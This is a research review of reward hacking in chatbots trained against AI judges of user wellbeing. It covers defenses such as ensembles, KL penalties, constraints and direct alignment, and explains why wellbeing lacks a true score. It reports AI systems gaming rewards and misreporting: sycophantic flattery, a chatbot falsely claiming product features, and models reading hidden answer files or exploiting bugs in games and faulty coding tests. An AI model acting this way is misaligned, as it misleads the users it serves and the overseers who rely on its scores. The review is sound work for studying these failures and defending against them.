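# Judging Defenses Against Reward Hacking When User Wellbeing Has No True Score

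## What has to be shown, and why no true score exists

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system learns to raise the score it is trained on without getting better at what the score is meant to measure. The problem matters for chatbots, which many people now consult about relationships, hard decisions and low moods. A developer who wants a chatbot to leave its users better off can have a second AI model score each conversation for how much good it did the user. The developer then trains the chatbot to raise that score, but the chatbot may learn to earn high scores without helping the user. Researchers have proposed many countermeasures, but it is unusually hard to tell whether any of them works for wellbeing, because there is no true score of a user's wellbeing to check the chatbot against.

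### Training against a judge

A language model writes by choosing each next piece of text according to probabilities, and training adjusts those probabilities. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, meaning a rule for choosing replies. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training procedure, known as reinforcement learning. The developer gives the model a prompt, the model writes responses, reward signals rate each one, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The model is never told why a reply scored well, and the update strengthens whatever the reply happened to contain.

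People can rate replies, but they are slow and expensive, so the rater is often another model, called the judge. Some judges are reward models, which learn from human comparisons of paired replies to output a single number. Others are general-purpose language models that read the reply alongside instructions. These instructions may include a rubric, a written list of weighted criteria that the judge checks one by one. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), the reward is the total weight of the wanted criteria that the reply meets and the unwanted criteria that it avoids, divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

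Suppose a rubric gives 3 points for acknowledging what the user feels, 5 for offering a concrete next step, and 4 for not urging the user to drop their friends. A kind reply with no next step earns 7 of 12 points, or 0.58. If the judge counts a walk as a next step, adding "perhaps go for a walk" raises the score to 1.0, even when a walk has nothing to do with the user's trouble. In a common training method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, the policy writes a batch of replies to the same prompt, and the update favors those that score above the batch's average. Even a trick that adds only a few hundredths of a point will therefore spread if the replies otherwise score the same.

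Researchers already train models this way for emotional support. *Kardia-R1* (Yuan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) used a rubric judge that scores replies for qualities such as emotional grounding and consistency with the user's personality. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to simulate a user with a backstory, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After each reply, the simulator updated a rating from 0 to 100 of how the user felt, and the final rating, divided by 100, was the reward. The policy, a small open model, went from 13.3 to 79.2 on a benchmark of such conversations. However, by default DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both training and the benchmark, so the improvement mostly reflects how well the policy learned to raise DeepSeek-V3's ratings and is only weak evidence about real people.

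Commercial developers use related methods. Anthropic trains its Claude models with reinforcement learning to respond appropriately when users talk about suicide or self-harm. The company bases its standard for an appropriate response on human preference data and on material it generates from its own thinking about Claude's character.

### How the score and the benefit come apart

In all these cases the training score is a proxy reward, a stand-in for something the developer wants but cannot score directly. Reward hacking means raising the proxy without raising what it stands for. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports a stricter definition from earlier work, in which the true objective has to fall. The looser definition is more useful here because a policy that learns to flatter users and leaves them no better or worse off has also failed.

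A model can hack a reward without any cunning. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) give the example of a policy that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary, which satisfies the "well-organized" criterion whatever the content. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions using a weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini. Every 20 training steps, both this judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. At first both scores rose. Around step 240 the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the weaker judge's score kept climbing to 72%. This later stage, in which the proxy score still rises while a better measure falls, is called overoptimization. They used the stronger judge's score as their gold signal, meaning a score treated as the truth when checking a policy, but they note that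 it is not ground truth.

Ordinary conversation is just as vulnerable to reward hacking. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), models had to produce what a person would say next. Their scores from a language-model judge, which favored long and superficially coherent replies, rose steadily, but they got much worse at predicting what the people had actually said.

In the best-known case outside the laboratory, users acted as the judge. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, whose training included a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding such behavior in check. Before release, the company's standard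 evaluations and a trial on a small number of users had generally looked good, but some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI relied on the positive results and released the update, then began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a post on the episode, the company faulted itself for focusing too much on short-term feedback. The user trial tested the model on real people but still missed the problem, because it measured whether they liked the model.

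### The main defenses

A defense, or countermeasure, is a change to the reward, the judge or the training procedure that aims to reduce reward hacking. Perhaps the most familiar is a limit on KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point, on the theory that judges are most reliable on the kind of text they have already seen. In practice the developer subtracts a penalty, so that the policy maximizes

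$$\mathbb{E}[\text{judge score}] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model it started from, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away.

Other defenses change the judge. If developers combine the scores of several judges, or average the weights of several reward models into one model, the policy gains less from exploiting any single judge's quirks. A stronger judge leaves fewer errors to exploit, though Mahmoud and colleagues found that even a strong one did not end the exploitation. Some developers keep updating the judge as the policy changes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes fresh human labels on the trained policy's own outputs as the main protection.

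A developer can also change the rubric. The method of Yang and colleagues drops a random share of the criteria at each training step, so that no one shortcut raises the score every time. Dropping 30 to 50% works best. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training begins. Constraints remove some harms from the total score and set a limit on them instead, so that extra helpfulness cannot offset them. Early stopping ends training when a warning sign suggests that further gains in the score are no longer real.

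Much of the evidence for these methods comes from medical and science questions, or from experiments in which a researcher treats one model's score as the truth. Applying that evidence to wellbeing requires an argument, because wellbeing has no true score to check results against.

### Why wellbeing has no gold signal

For some tasks, a better measure than the judge is readily available. A computer program can be run against tests. In the dialogue experiment, the transcripts contained what the person said next. Even for open-ended medical questions, physicians can write down what a good answer must contain, as they did for the benchmark on which Yang and colleagues saw their scores diverge.

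The first difficulty in measuring wellbeing is deciding what to measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry describes wellbeing as what is ultimately good for a person, and sorts theories of it into three standard types. Hedonists hold that it consists in pleasure or happiness. Desire theorists hold that it consists in getting what one wants. Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. This classification, which the philosopher Derek Parfit proposed in 1984, is itself disputed, and *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues for a broader one.

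Statisticians measure wellbeing in several ways. The OECD (2025), an organization of mostly wealthy countries, divides subjective wellbeing into three components: how people evaluate their lives, how they feel, and eudaimonia, a sense of worth, meaning and purpose. Close to 90% of its member states now ask about life satisfaction in national surveys, and practice has converged on a standard measure. The OECD reports that approaches to measuring feelings and eudaimonia still differ. The best-established measure therefore covers how people evaluate their lives as a whole, which is probably the component that a single conversation is least likely to change noticeably.

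These disagreements affect how to grade a reply. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should offer a mode trained for long-term wellbeing. It describes a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. The comforting answer is that the other person is probably just busy. That answer does some good every night if wellbeing means feeling good, but weeks of it may do harm if wellbeing is closer to flourishing, because the user puts off looking honestly at the situation. A judge that reads only one evening's conversation will see the user calm down, but will miss any harm that builds up over weeks.

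The example also shows how late the effects can come. The outcomes that Anderson and colleagues care about include reduced regret, progress toward goals and better relationships, which may take weeks to appear and happen outside the transcript. A company that runs a chatbot rarely learns whether the conversation changed what the user did next or helped with the original problem. Two conversations can end with the same grateful message, after which one user phones a friend and the other comes back at three in the morning with the same question. No judge, however capable, can see these later outcomes in the original transcripts.

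Users' own ratings can't serve as a true score, because the conversation can change the person giving the rating, though asking users will have to play some part later on. Anderson and colleagues note that in emotional support a reply can shape the user's beliefs, decisions and reliance on the system after the conversation ends. A user may report being more satisfied because a chatbot persuaded them that quitting a job in anger was brave. An honest conversation can also make someone more aware of how badly things are going, so their rating may drop just as their prospects improve. In the most serious reported cases, in which users slid into delusion, relatives who read the exchanges said the users had come to treat ordinary supportive language as part of the evidence that the delusion was true.

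Fresh human labels have the same problem. The Beam developers hold that only new labels on the trained policy's outputs can reliably detect drift from what people prefer. That may well be right when preference is the target. When the target is wellbeing, new labels show whether people still like the replies, and OpenAI already knew in April 2025 that they did.

Wellbeing can still be measured, and Anderson and colleagues themselves recommend established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. But there is no single score that everyone could agree to treat as the truth when scores conflict. Other open-ended tasks differ only in degree, since true quality usually can't be observed in those either.

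### What the judge's score contains

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum of three parts. Applied to wellbeing, it reads:

$$\text{judge score} = \text{true benefit} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

True benefit is how much the conversation helped the user, expressed on the judge's scale. Bias is what the judge systematically adds to the score for features that do not help, such as length, flattery or a soothing tone. Noise is random variation in the score, so the same judge may give the same transcript an 8 on one reading and a 7 on the next. In these terms, reward hacking is training that raises the average bias while the average true benefit stays flat or falls.

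Averaging over enough conversations removes the noise but not the bias, which limits what some safeguards can do. RLVER presents the deterministic scores of its simulated user as an answer to reward hacking. Determinism removes noise, but a judge that overrates warm clichés will still overrate them consistently.

The formula doesn't define wellbeing, so the division between benefit and bias depends on the evaluator's theory of wellbeing. A hedonist would count the comfort in "they're probably just busy" as benefit, while someone who cares about flourishing might count most of it as bias. The evaluator therefore has to say what counts as benefit before measuring anything, or two people may read the same result in opposite ways.

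To claim that a defense works for wellbeing is to claim something about a difference. Take two policies with the same starting model, the same training data and the same kinds of users, one trained with the defense and one without. The defense works if the defended policy does users more good on average. With noise averaged away, the judge's view of the two policies is

$$J_D - J_U = (W_D - W_U) + (B_D - B_U)$$

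where $J$ is the average judge score, $W$ the average true benefit and $B$ the average bias, for the defended policy ($D$) and the undefended one ($U$). The quantity of interest is $W_D - W_U$. A bias that was the same for both policies would cancel, so a judge that overrated everything by two points would do no damage here. Yang and colleagues reason in a similar way when they decline to interpret the size of the gap between their two judges and look only at whether the curves diverge during training. But in a comparison of defended and undefended policies there is no reason to expect the bias to be equal, because changing it is the purpose of the defense.

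In an invented example that recurs in this report, a judge scores conversations for user benefit from 0 to 10. It gives the undefended policy an average of 8.7 and the defended policy 8.1. Suppose the undefended policy's average consists of 6.5 points of true benefit and 2.2 of bias. The defended policy's average could then break down in at least two ways.

| Policy (invented figures) | Judge's score | True benefit | Bias |
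|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 8.7 | 6.5 | 2.2 |
| Defended, if the defense works | 8.1 | 7.4 | 0.7 |
| Defended, if the defense does harm | 8.1 | 6.2 | 1.9 |

Users gain 0.9 points of true benefit if the defense works and lose 0.3 if it does harm. The judge's score drops by 0.6 either way, so an evaluator who has only the judge's scores cannot tell which row is real. Scoring more conversations would only estimate the 8.7 and the 8.1 more precisely. A higher score for the defended policy would not settle the question either, since an 8.9 could still be 6.2 points of benefit and 2.7 of bias.

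Evidence that a defense reduces hacking doesn't show that it helps users. Bias falls in both rows, but in the harmful one users end up worse off even though the defense reduces the policy's gaming of the judge by 0.3 points. A tight limit on KL divergence could cause this by holding back real improvement along with the gaming. Training against flattery may also overshoot. Anthropic found in testing that the pushback it had emphasized in training Claude Haiku 4.5 could feel excessive to users.

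When the judge's score drops by 0.6 points, the defended policy is better for users only if the defense removed more than 0.6 points of bias. Checking whether it did requires information about the bias or the benefit from a source other than this judge.

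## Experiments that use an artificial true reward

A researcher can get a second source of information by defining one model's scores as the true reward and training a policy against a weaker judge. The researcher can then measure how much true reward the policy gained or lost, and whether a defense made any difference.

### A reward model declared to be the truth

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced the method in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They wanted to measure how true quality changes as a policy is optimized more strongly against its judge. They couldn't afford enough human ratings for this, so they replaced the human raters with a model.

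Gao and colleagues started with an existing reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose count is a rough measure of its size). They treated its scores as the truth, which made it the gold reward model. A policy wrote pairs of replies to a broad range of written instructions, and the gold model scored both replies in each pair. The higher-scoring reply was labeled "preferred". This produced 100,000 labeled comparisons, a tenth of which they kept for testing. They then trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on the comparisons to predict which reply the gold model would prefer. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Finally, they optimized policies against a proxy and used the gold model only to evaluate those policies.

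The experiments used two optimization methods, reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged. The policy writes n replies to a prompt, and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. A larger n puts more pressure on the proxy, because a larger set of replies is more likely to contain one that the proxy badly overrates.

One of the paper's samples shows this happening with a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. From 10 replies, the proxy picked the correct answer, "A sponge", which scored 0.23 with the proxy and 0.48 with the gold model. From 100 replies, it picked a description of a tornado, which scored 0.90 with the proxy and −0.34 with the gold model. From 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge, so the gold model is evidently not a reliable judge of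 riddles. Single questions are noisy, as the paper notes, and the trend is clear only in averages.

### Where the two curves peak

Gao and colleagues shifted the scores so that the starting policy averages zero, and measured how far a policy has moved by $d$, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n sampling, the average gold score followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

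and for reinforcement learning it followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how strongly the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly overoptimization lowers it. Both vary with factors such as the size of the proxy and the amount of data it was trained on. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying different shapes rather than deriving them from theory. But they chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

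The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, $\alpha - 2\beta d$, is zero. This happens at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the gold score is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. (One caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum score, which looks like a slip, since that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) At twice the peak distance, the gold score is back to its starting value of zero.

With invented values of $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gold score peaks at 0.80, where $d = 2$ and the KL divergence is 4. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so a divergence of 4 corresponds to about 147 replies. The gold score is 0.67 with 10 replies, but it falls from its peak to 0.76 with 1,000 and 0.53 with 60,000. The proxy's score keeps rising because its top-scoring reply comes from an ever larger set, so a developer who saw only that score would keep increasing n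 well past 147.

For reinforcement learning the slope is $\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta$, so the score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where its height is $\beta d$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, also invented, the gold score peaks at 0.90 when the KL divergence is about 20, and returns to zero when it is about 148. The formula fails very close to the starting point, where its slope would be infinite. Reinforcement learning also moved much further in KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for a similar rise in score, so the same KL divergence can correspond to very different amounts of optimization under the two methods.

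Random error alone would not normally make the gold score fall after its peak. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise, with both normally distributed, selecting for high proxy scores would still raise the gold score. If the gold score and the noise had equal variances, each extra point of proxy score would bring half a point of gold on average. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to the proxy's behavior on unfamiliar text. A proxy trained only on data in which longer answers are better may keep rewarding length long after it has stopped helping. This bias grows as the policy moves further from its starting point.

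### What the method said about defenses

Gao and colleagues also tested the KL penalty. For a given distance from the starting policy, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably raise the gold score. It had the same effect as stopping training earlier, although they warn that this could depend on their training settings. Bigger proxies and more data did help. They also used their formula to estimate the benefit of retraining the proxy. If the policy covers the same distance in $k$ rounds, with a newly trained proxy for each, the gold score should end up higher by $\beta d \log k$. They calculated this from the fitted curve under simplifying assumptions and left the testing to others.

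**Ensembles.** Ensembles, which score each reply with several reward models, attracted the most attention of any defense. Their effectiveness depends heavily on how they combine the scores. Suppose three reward models give one reply 6, 6 and 9, and another reply 7, 7 and 7. Both average 7, so an ensemble that averages rates them equally. Taking the lowest score gives 6 for the first and 7 for the second. Subtracting half the variance from the average gives the same results, because the first reply's scores have a variance of 2 and the second's have a variance of 0. Both of these conservative rules penalize a reply that only one model scores highly.

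Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested all three rules on general instructions, with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. Each ensemble had five proxies trained on the same data, which differed only in their random starting conditions and the order in which they saw the data. In one version, they flipped a quarter of the gold model's labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. In best-of-n sampling, the final gold score was about 30% higher with ensembles than the average for single proxies, and about 75% higher with the noisy labels (up to 70% according to the abstract). These percentages call for some caution because the zero point of a reward model's scale is arbitrary.

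The conservative rules showed no overoptimization in best-of-n sampling, though plain averaging did when the labels were noisy. Under reinforcement learning, the conservative rules reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty weight of 0.01. A single proxy needed a penalty weight of 0.2, which limited performance considerably.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?*. They trained reward models on human preferences for three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, replying helpfully in a conversation, and summarizing news accurately. Some of their ensembles contained five models that shared their pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. In others, each of the five was pretrained separately, which is expensive but makes their errors less alike. They used a larger reward model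 as the gold signal, then checked the results with Google's general-purpose model PaLM 2.

For the Reddit summaries, the largest proxies chose from 64 candidates. When a single proxy chose, the larger reward model scored the chosen summary higher than one from the starting policy 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared pretraining and to 90.0% for one whose members were pretrained separately. In conversation, with 32 candidates, the corresponding figures were 77.9%, 80.5% and 81.6%. These gains are modest, and those for the factual summaries were smaller still.

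Reward hacking also persisted in every kind of ensemble. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half the replies contained lists, compared with roughly 8% of the replies in the human preference data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, which avoided the risk of getting them wrong. The ensembles could not stop any of this because all their members rewarded it. If three members all give a flattering reply a 9, the average and minimum are both 9 and the variance is 0.

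PaLM 2 also detected more hacking under reinforcement learning than the larger reward model. The larger model was trained on the same preferences as the proxies, so it probably shared some of their mistakes. The choice of gold signal therefore affected how well the defense appeared to work.

Later work mostly reduced the computation that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) put three scoring heads on one shared model and tested them against a gold model of 6.7 billion parameters. Under ordinary training, the gold score again rose and then fell. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes several successors, including averaging the parameters of differently trained reward models and combining specialized sub-models within one judge. Needing less computation makes ensembles easier to use, but it doesn't correct errors that all the judges share.

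**Constraints.** In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) tried to stop a policy from pushing each reward beyond the point where it is useful. They trained GPT-2, a small language model that was already old by then, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward measured how closely the model's wording matched the real next line, and another measured whether the two lines had the same intent, such as asking a question. The gold signal was an average of other automatic measures of the text's vocabulary and variety.

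They first trained policies on each reward separately and looked for the value at which the gold signal began to fall, which they call the proxy point. They then fitted a surface to these results to find the best pair of values for the two rewards together. In the most successful version of the defense, a new policy stays as close as it can to its starting point while bringing each reward to its target:

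$$\max_\pi \min_\mu \left[ v_0(\pi) + \sum_i \mu_i \left( v_i(\pi) - \theta_i \right) \right]$$

Here $v_0$ is higher the closer the policy stays to its starting point, $v_i$ is the average of reward $i$, and $\theta_i$ is that reward's target. The weights $\mu_i$ change during training. While a reward is below its target, its weight rises, so training puts more emphasis on increasing it. If the reward overshoots, its weight can turn negative, and training then lowers the reward.

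This method reached a higher gold score than ordinary reinforcement learning and held up better when training ran three times as long. Moskovitz and colleagues show the gain in graphs without stating its size. Targets 10% too high or too low gave worse results, so the method depends on locating the proxy points fairly accurately. Locating them took ten training runs scored with the gold signal. A second version needed only one run but still used the gold signal during it. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), which reimplemented the defense with a language-model reward, also used a gold model's scores to find the proxy point. A developer with no gold signal therefore could not set up this defense as designed, let alone evaluate it.

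**Direct alignment.** Some training methods drop the separate reward model. They take pairs of replies in which people preferred one to the other, and make the preferred reply more likely relative to its rival. The best known, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\left( \beta \left[ \log \frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \log \frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)} \right] \right)$$

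where $y^+$ is the preferred reply, $y^-$ is the other one, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. As in the KL penalty, $\beta$ controls how closely the policy keeps to its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. With no judge to exploit, one might hope that reward hacking would disappear.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. Their gold signal was how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset. As policies moved further from their starting point, quality by this measure rose and then fell under all three methods. The policies allowed to move furthest often did best after a quarter of the first pass through the data, then got worse. The curve that Gao and colleagues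 used for reinforcement learning also fit these results well when GPT-4's preferences replaced the gold score.

IPO was less prone to overoptimization than the other two methods, and showed little or none with the largest model. Correcting for length did not eliminate overoptimization and may have made it worse. The study compares whole curves and reports no single figure for the gain from using direct alignment as a defense. The usual training statistics were also a poor guide to quality. Among models of the same size, getting better at telling preferred replies from rejected ones had no clear relationship with writing better summaries.

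### Planting a known bias in the judge

All of these experiments compare two models' scores, and the gap between them mixes together many different errors. Wang and colleagues, whose formula splits a judge's score into benefit, bias and noise, built a 2026 version of the artificial experiment in which the experimenter chooses the error. Their environment, called CHERRL, uses two judges. One scores a reply against a rubric. The other checks whether the reply has one particular irrelevant feature and, if so, adds a bonus:

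$$\text{training score} = \text{clean score} + 0.5 \times b$$

Here $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. The policy trains on the total, while the experimenters track the two parts separately. The score is "clean" only in that it lacks the planted bonus. It still contains any biases of the first judge, and Wang and colleagues treat it as a working reference for quality.

The experiments used four planted biases, one at a time: a lexical bias toward certain words, a tone bias toward phrases that wish the user well, a self-praise bias toward claims that the answer is excellent, and a format bias toward a rigid three-part structure. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, was trained with each bias on two tasks, following detailed instructions and answering medical questions, giving eight settings.

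Because the bonus is known, Wang and colleagues could determine when hacking began. They looked for the first step at which the training score had diverged from the clean score and the planted feature had become common among the top-scoring replies. They tried twelve combinations of thresholds and took the step that came up most often. The last column below gives each trained model's score on a separate benchmark for its task. Models trained without a planted bias scored 33.3 for instructions and 47.4 for medical questions.

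| Task | Planted bias | Onset (step) | Odds ratio | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Lexical | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Format | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| Instructions | Tone | No hacking | – | – |
| Medical questions | Tone | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| Medical questions | Lexical | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| Medical questions | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
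| Medical questions | Format | No hacking | – | – |

Wang and colleagues suspect that the model rarely produced the planted feature in the two settings without hacking, and so had little chance to learn that doing so increased its reward. Longer training might have changed that.

Their explanation for the different onsets is the odds ratio, which compares how common a feature is in successful and unsuccessful replies during the first 60 steps, before any hacking has begun. If 5% of successful replies and 9% of unsuccessful ones contain self-praise, the odds ratio is 5/95 divided by 9/91, or 0.53. A ratio above 1 means that the feature tends to accompany good work, so training that rewards good work will spread the feature too. When the ratio is well below 1, the feature is more common in unsuccessful replies, and the policy takes longer to learn that it earns a bonus. Within each task, hacking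 always began earlier for features with higher ratios. This pattern does not hold across tasks, since the lexical bias has a higher ratio for instructions than for medical questions, but hacking began later for instructions. The explanation is plausible, but it has been tested on only three hacked runs per task.

Hacking usually spread fast once it began. The format bias was the exception, probably because the model had trouble producing the format. When Wang and colleagues directly asked for each feature, the model produced the format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time.

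The hacked models all did worse on their own task's benchmark than models trained without the planted bias. On instructions, they scored below even the untrained model's 31.7. On medical questions, the lexical and tone runs stayed slightly above the untrained model's 42.8, so hacking erased most of the gain from training. Self-praise lowered scores the most in both tasks. It was also the last bias to take hold, so a check at step 400 would have missed it.

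The damage did not always show up on other benchmarks. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which a language model compares answers, the instruction-following model that had learned self-praise scored higher (10.5) than the one trained without a planted bias (8.5). Wang and colleagues suggest that the evaluator may share the hacked model's bias, which would be a problem for any plan to check a policy with other judges.

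The CHERRL paper also presents an AI agent that estimates from training logs when hacking began, without access to the clean score. The better version of the agent was off by a total of 120 steps across the six hacked runs, while a simpler monitor that examined sampled steps one at a time missed the hacking in three of them. CHERRL would be well suited to testing defenses, but the paper does not test any.

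### Cheating that a program can check

Other work from 2026 uses tasks that need no gold reward model because cheating can be detected directly. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) tests models on text games such as Wordle and gives them access to a mock file system with planted cheats. In some games a hidden file contains the answer, and in others the game's code has a bug that the model can exploit. A program records each use of a planted cheat. Across 12 models and 21 games, the average hack rate was 17.2%, counting a series of three games as hacked if the model cheated at least once.

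They tested instructions as a defense. In three of the games, telling five models to follow the rules reduced cheating, and explicitly forbidding hacking reduced it further but didn't eliminate it. A model could also resist one cheat and still use another. GPT-5.4 never opened the hidden answer file, but it exploited the bugs in 28% of its runs.

Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, worked with coding tasks whose tests are deliberately wrong, so that a model can pass only by cheating. They compared passages in which a model decides to cheat with passages in which it declines, and found a direction $v$ in the model's internal activity that separates the two. Their defense limits how far the activity $h$ can go in that direction:

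$$h \leftarrow h - \max(0, \; v \cdot h - \tau)\, v$$

The method leaves activity below the threshold $\tau$ unchanged and lowers anything above it to $\tau$. This significantly reduced hacking with little loss of the model's abilities, and directions found in coding also reduced hacking in some tasks in ordinary language. However, a language model had labeled the passages, and its labels had an F1 score of 0.784 against human labels, where 1 is perfect.

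A record of cheating is stronger evidence than a reward model's score, but it covers only the cheats that someone thought to plant or rule out.

None of the gold signals in these experiments measured how a person fared after talking to a model. The medical questions in CHERRL are the closest to wellbeing, but a language model assigned the clean score for those using a rubric.

| Defense | Task | Gold signal | Result |
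|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty (Gao and colleagues) | General instructions | 6-billion-parameter reward model | No measurable gain at a given KL divergence; similar to stopping early |
| Ensemble (Coste and colleagues) | General instructions | 7-billion-parameter reward model | Best-of-n gold score up about 30%, or 75% with noisy labels |
| Ensemble (Eisenstein and colleagues) | Reddit summaries, helpful conversation, factual news summaries | Larger reward model; PaLM 2 | Win rate on Reddit summaries up from 85.3% to 90.0%; shared hacks remained |
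| Constraints (Moskovitz and colleagues) | Next line of an everyday conversation | Average of automatic text measures | Higher gold score, shown only in graphs |
| Direct alignment (Rafailov and colleagues) | Reddit summaries | GPT-4's preferences | Quality still rose and then fell; IPO less affected |
| None tested: CHERRL (Wang and colleagues) | Detailed instructions, medical questions | Rubric judge without the planted bias | Hacking in six of eight settings |
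| Instruction not to hack (Roth and colleagues) | Text games | Program that records planted cheats | Less cheating, but not none |
| Limit on internal activity (Meek and colleagues) | Coding tasks with faulty tests | Passing the tests, which requires cheating | Significantly less cheating |

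## What the artificial experiments can and cannot show about wellbeing

A developer may read that, in an experiment with a gold reward model, a defended policy ended up with more gold reward than an undefended one, and conclude that the defense will also leave users with more true benefit. That conclusion assumes that a wellbeing judge is related to true benefit in much the same way that the experiment's proxy was related to its gold model.

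The experiments support the claim about gold reward, but comparing wellbeing to a gold model is only an analogy. Gao and colleagues measured the gap between a reward model and the labels it learned from. They did not measure the gap between those labels and what people actually want, and they called this the main limitation of their work. For wellbeing, this second gap is probably the larger one.

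### Where wellbeing differs from a gold reward model

A gold reward model scores the same text as the proxy, so whatever it rewards is in that text, and a better judge could in principle find it. A user's benefit, however, depends partly on facts that never enter the conversation and on what the user does afterwards. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates this situation. Simulated customers asked a chatbot which of three products to buy. The chatbot had a table of product features that the customers could not see. A customer who bought nothing got a utility of 0, and one whose purchase lacked a needed feature got −1. Otherwise, utility was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when a suitable product cost $400 scored 0.8.

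Liang and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-2-7B, on ratings that customers gave right after the conversation. Satisfaction rose while average utility fell below zero. In one case, the trained model told a customer who wanted 8K resolution that two of the options had it, when neither did. A gold reward model given only the conversation could not detect that false claim.

In most of these experiments, a language model also produced the true scores, so another language model can learn to predict them. Gao and colleagues' gold model and proxies shared an architecture, which may partly explain why larger proxies and more data helped. A judge of wellbeing could not learn to predict outcomes that the transcript does not determine, however much training data it had.

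*Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) gives reason for caution from a related problem, predicting which answers will engage users on a real platform. Predictors trained on synthetic answers ranked other synthetic answers almost perfectly, with an average correlation of 0.947. On real answers the correlation was −0.073, too weak to be useful. Predictors trained on real answers also worked on synthetic ones (0.759), but a developer who relies on artificial experiments needs results that transfer from synthetic answers to real ones.

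The judge's errors must also resemble those in the experiment. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) trained models on preferences from three sources: paid human raters, a pool of 13 simulated raters with a quarter of the labels flipped at random, and a single GPT-4 prompt. With the human raters and the noisy pool, quality rose and then fell as optimization continued. With the single prompt it never fell, although that prompt agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another. A researcher who relied on the single prompt would have optimized for too long and ranked best-of-1,024 sampling far above reinforcement learning, although reinforcement learning did better of the two with human feedback.

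Dubois and colleagues got realistic behavior by adding random disagreement. Random disagreement probably isn't enough for a wellbeing judge, because the judge's most worrying errors are systematic and other judges may share them.

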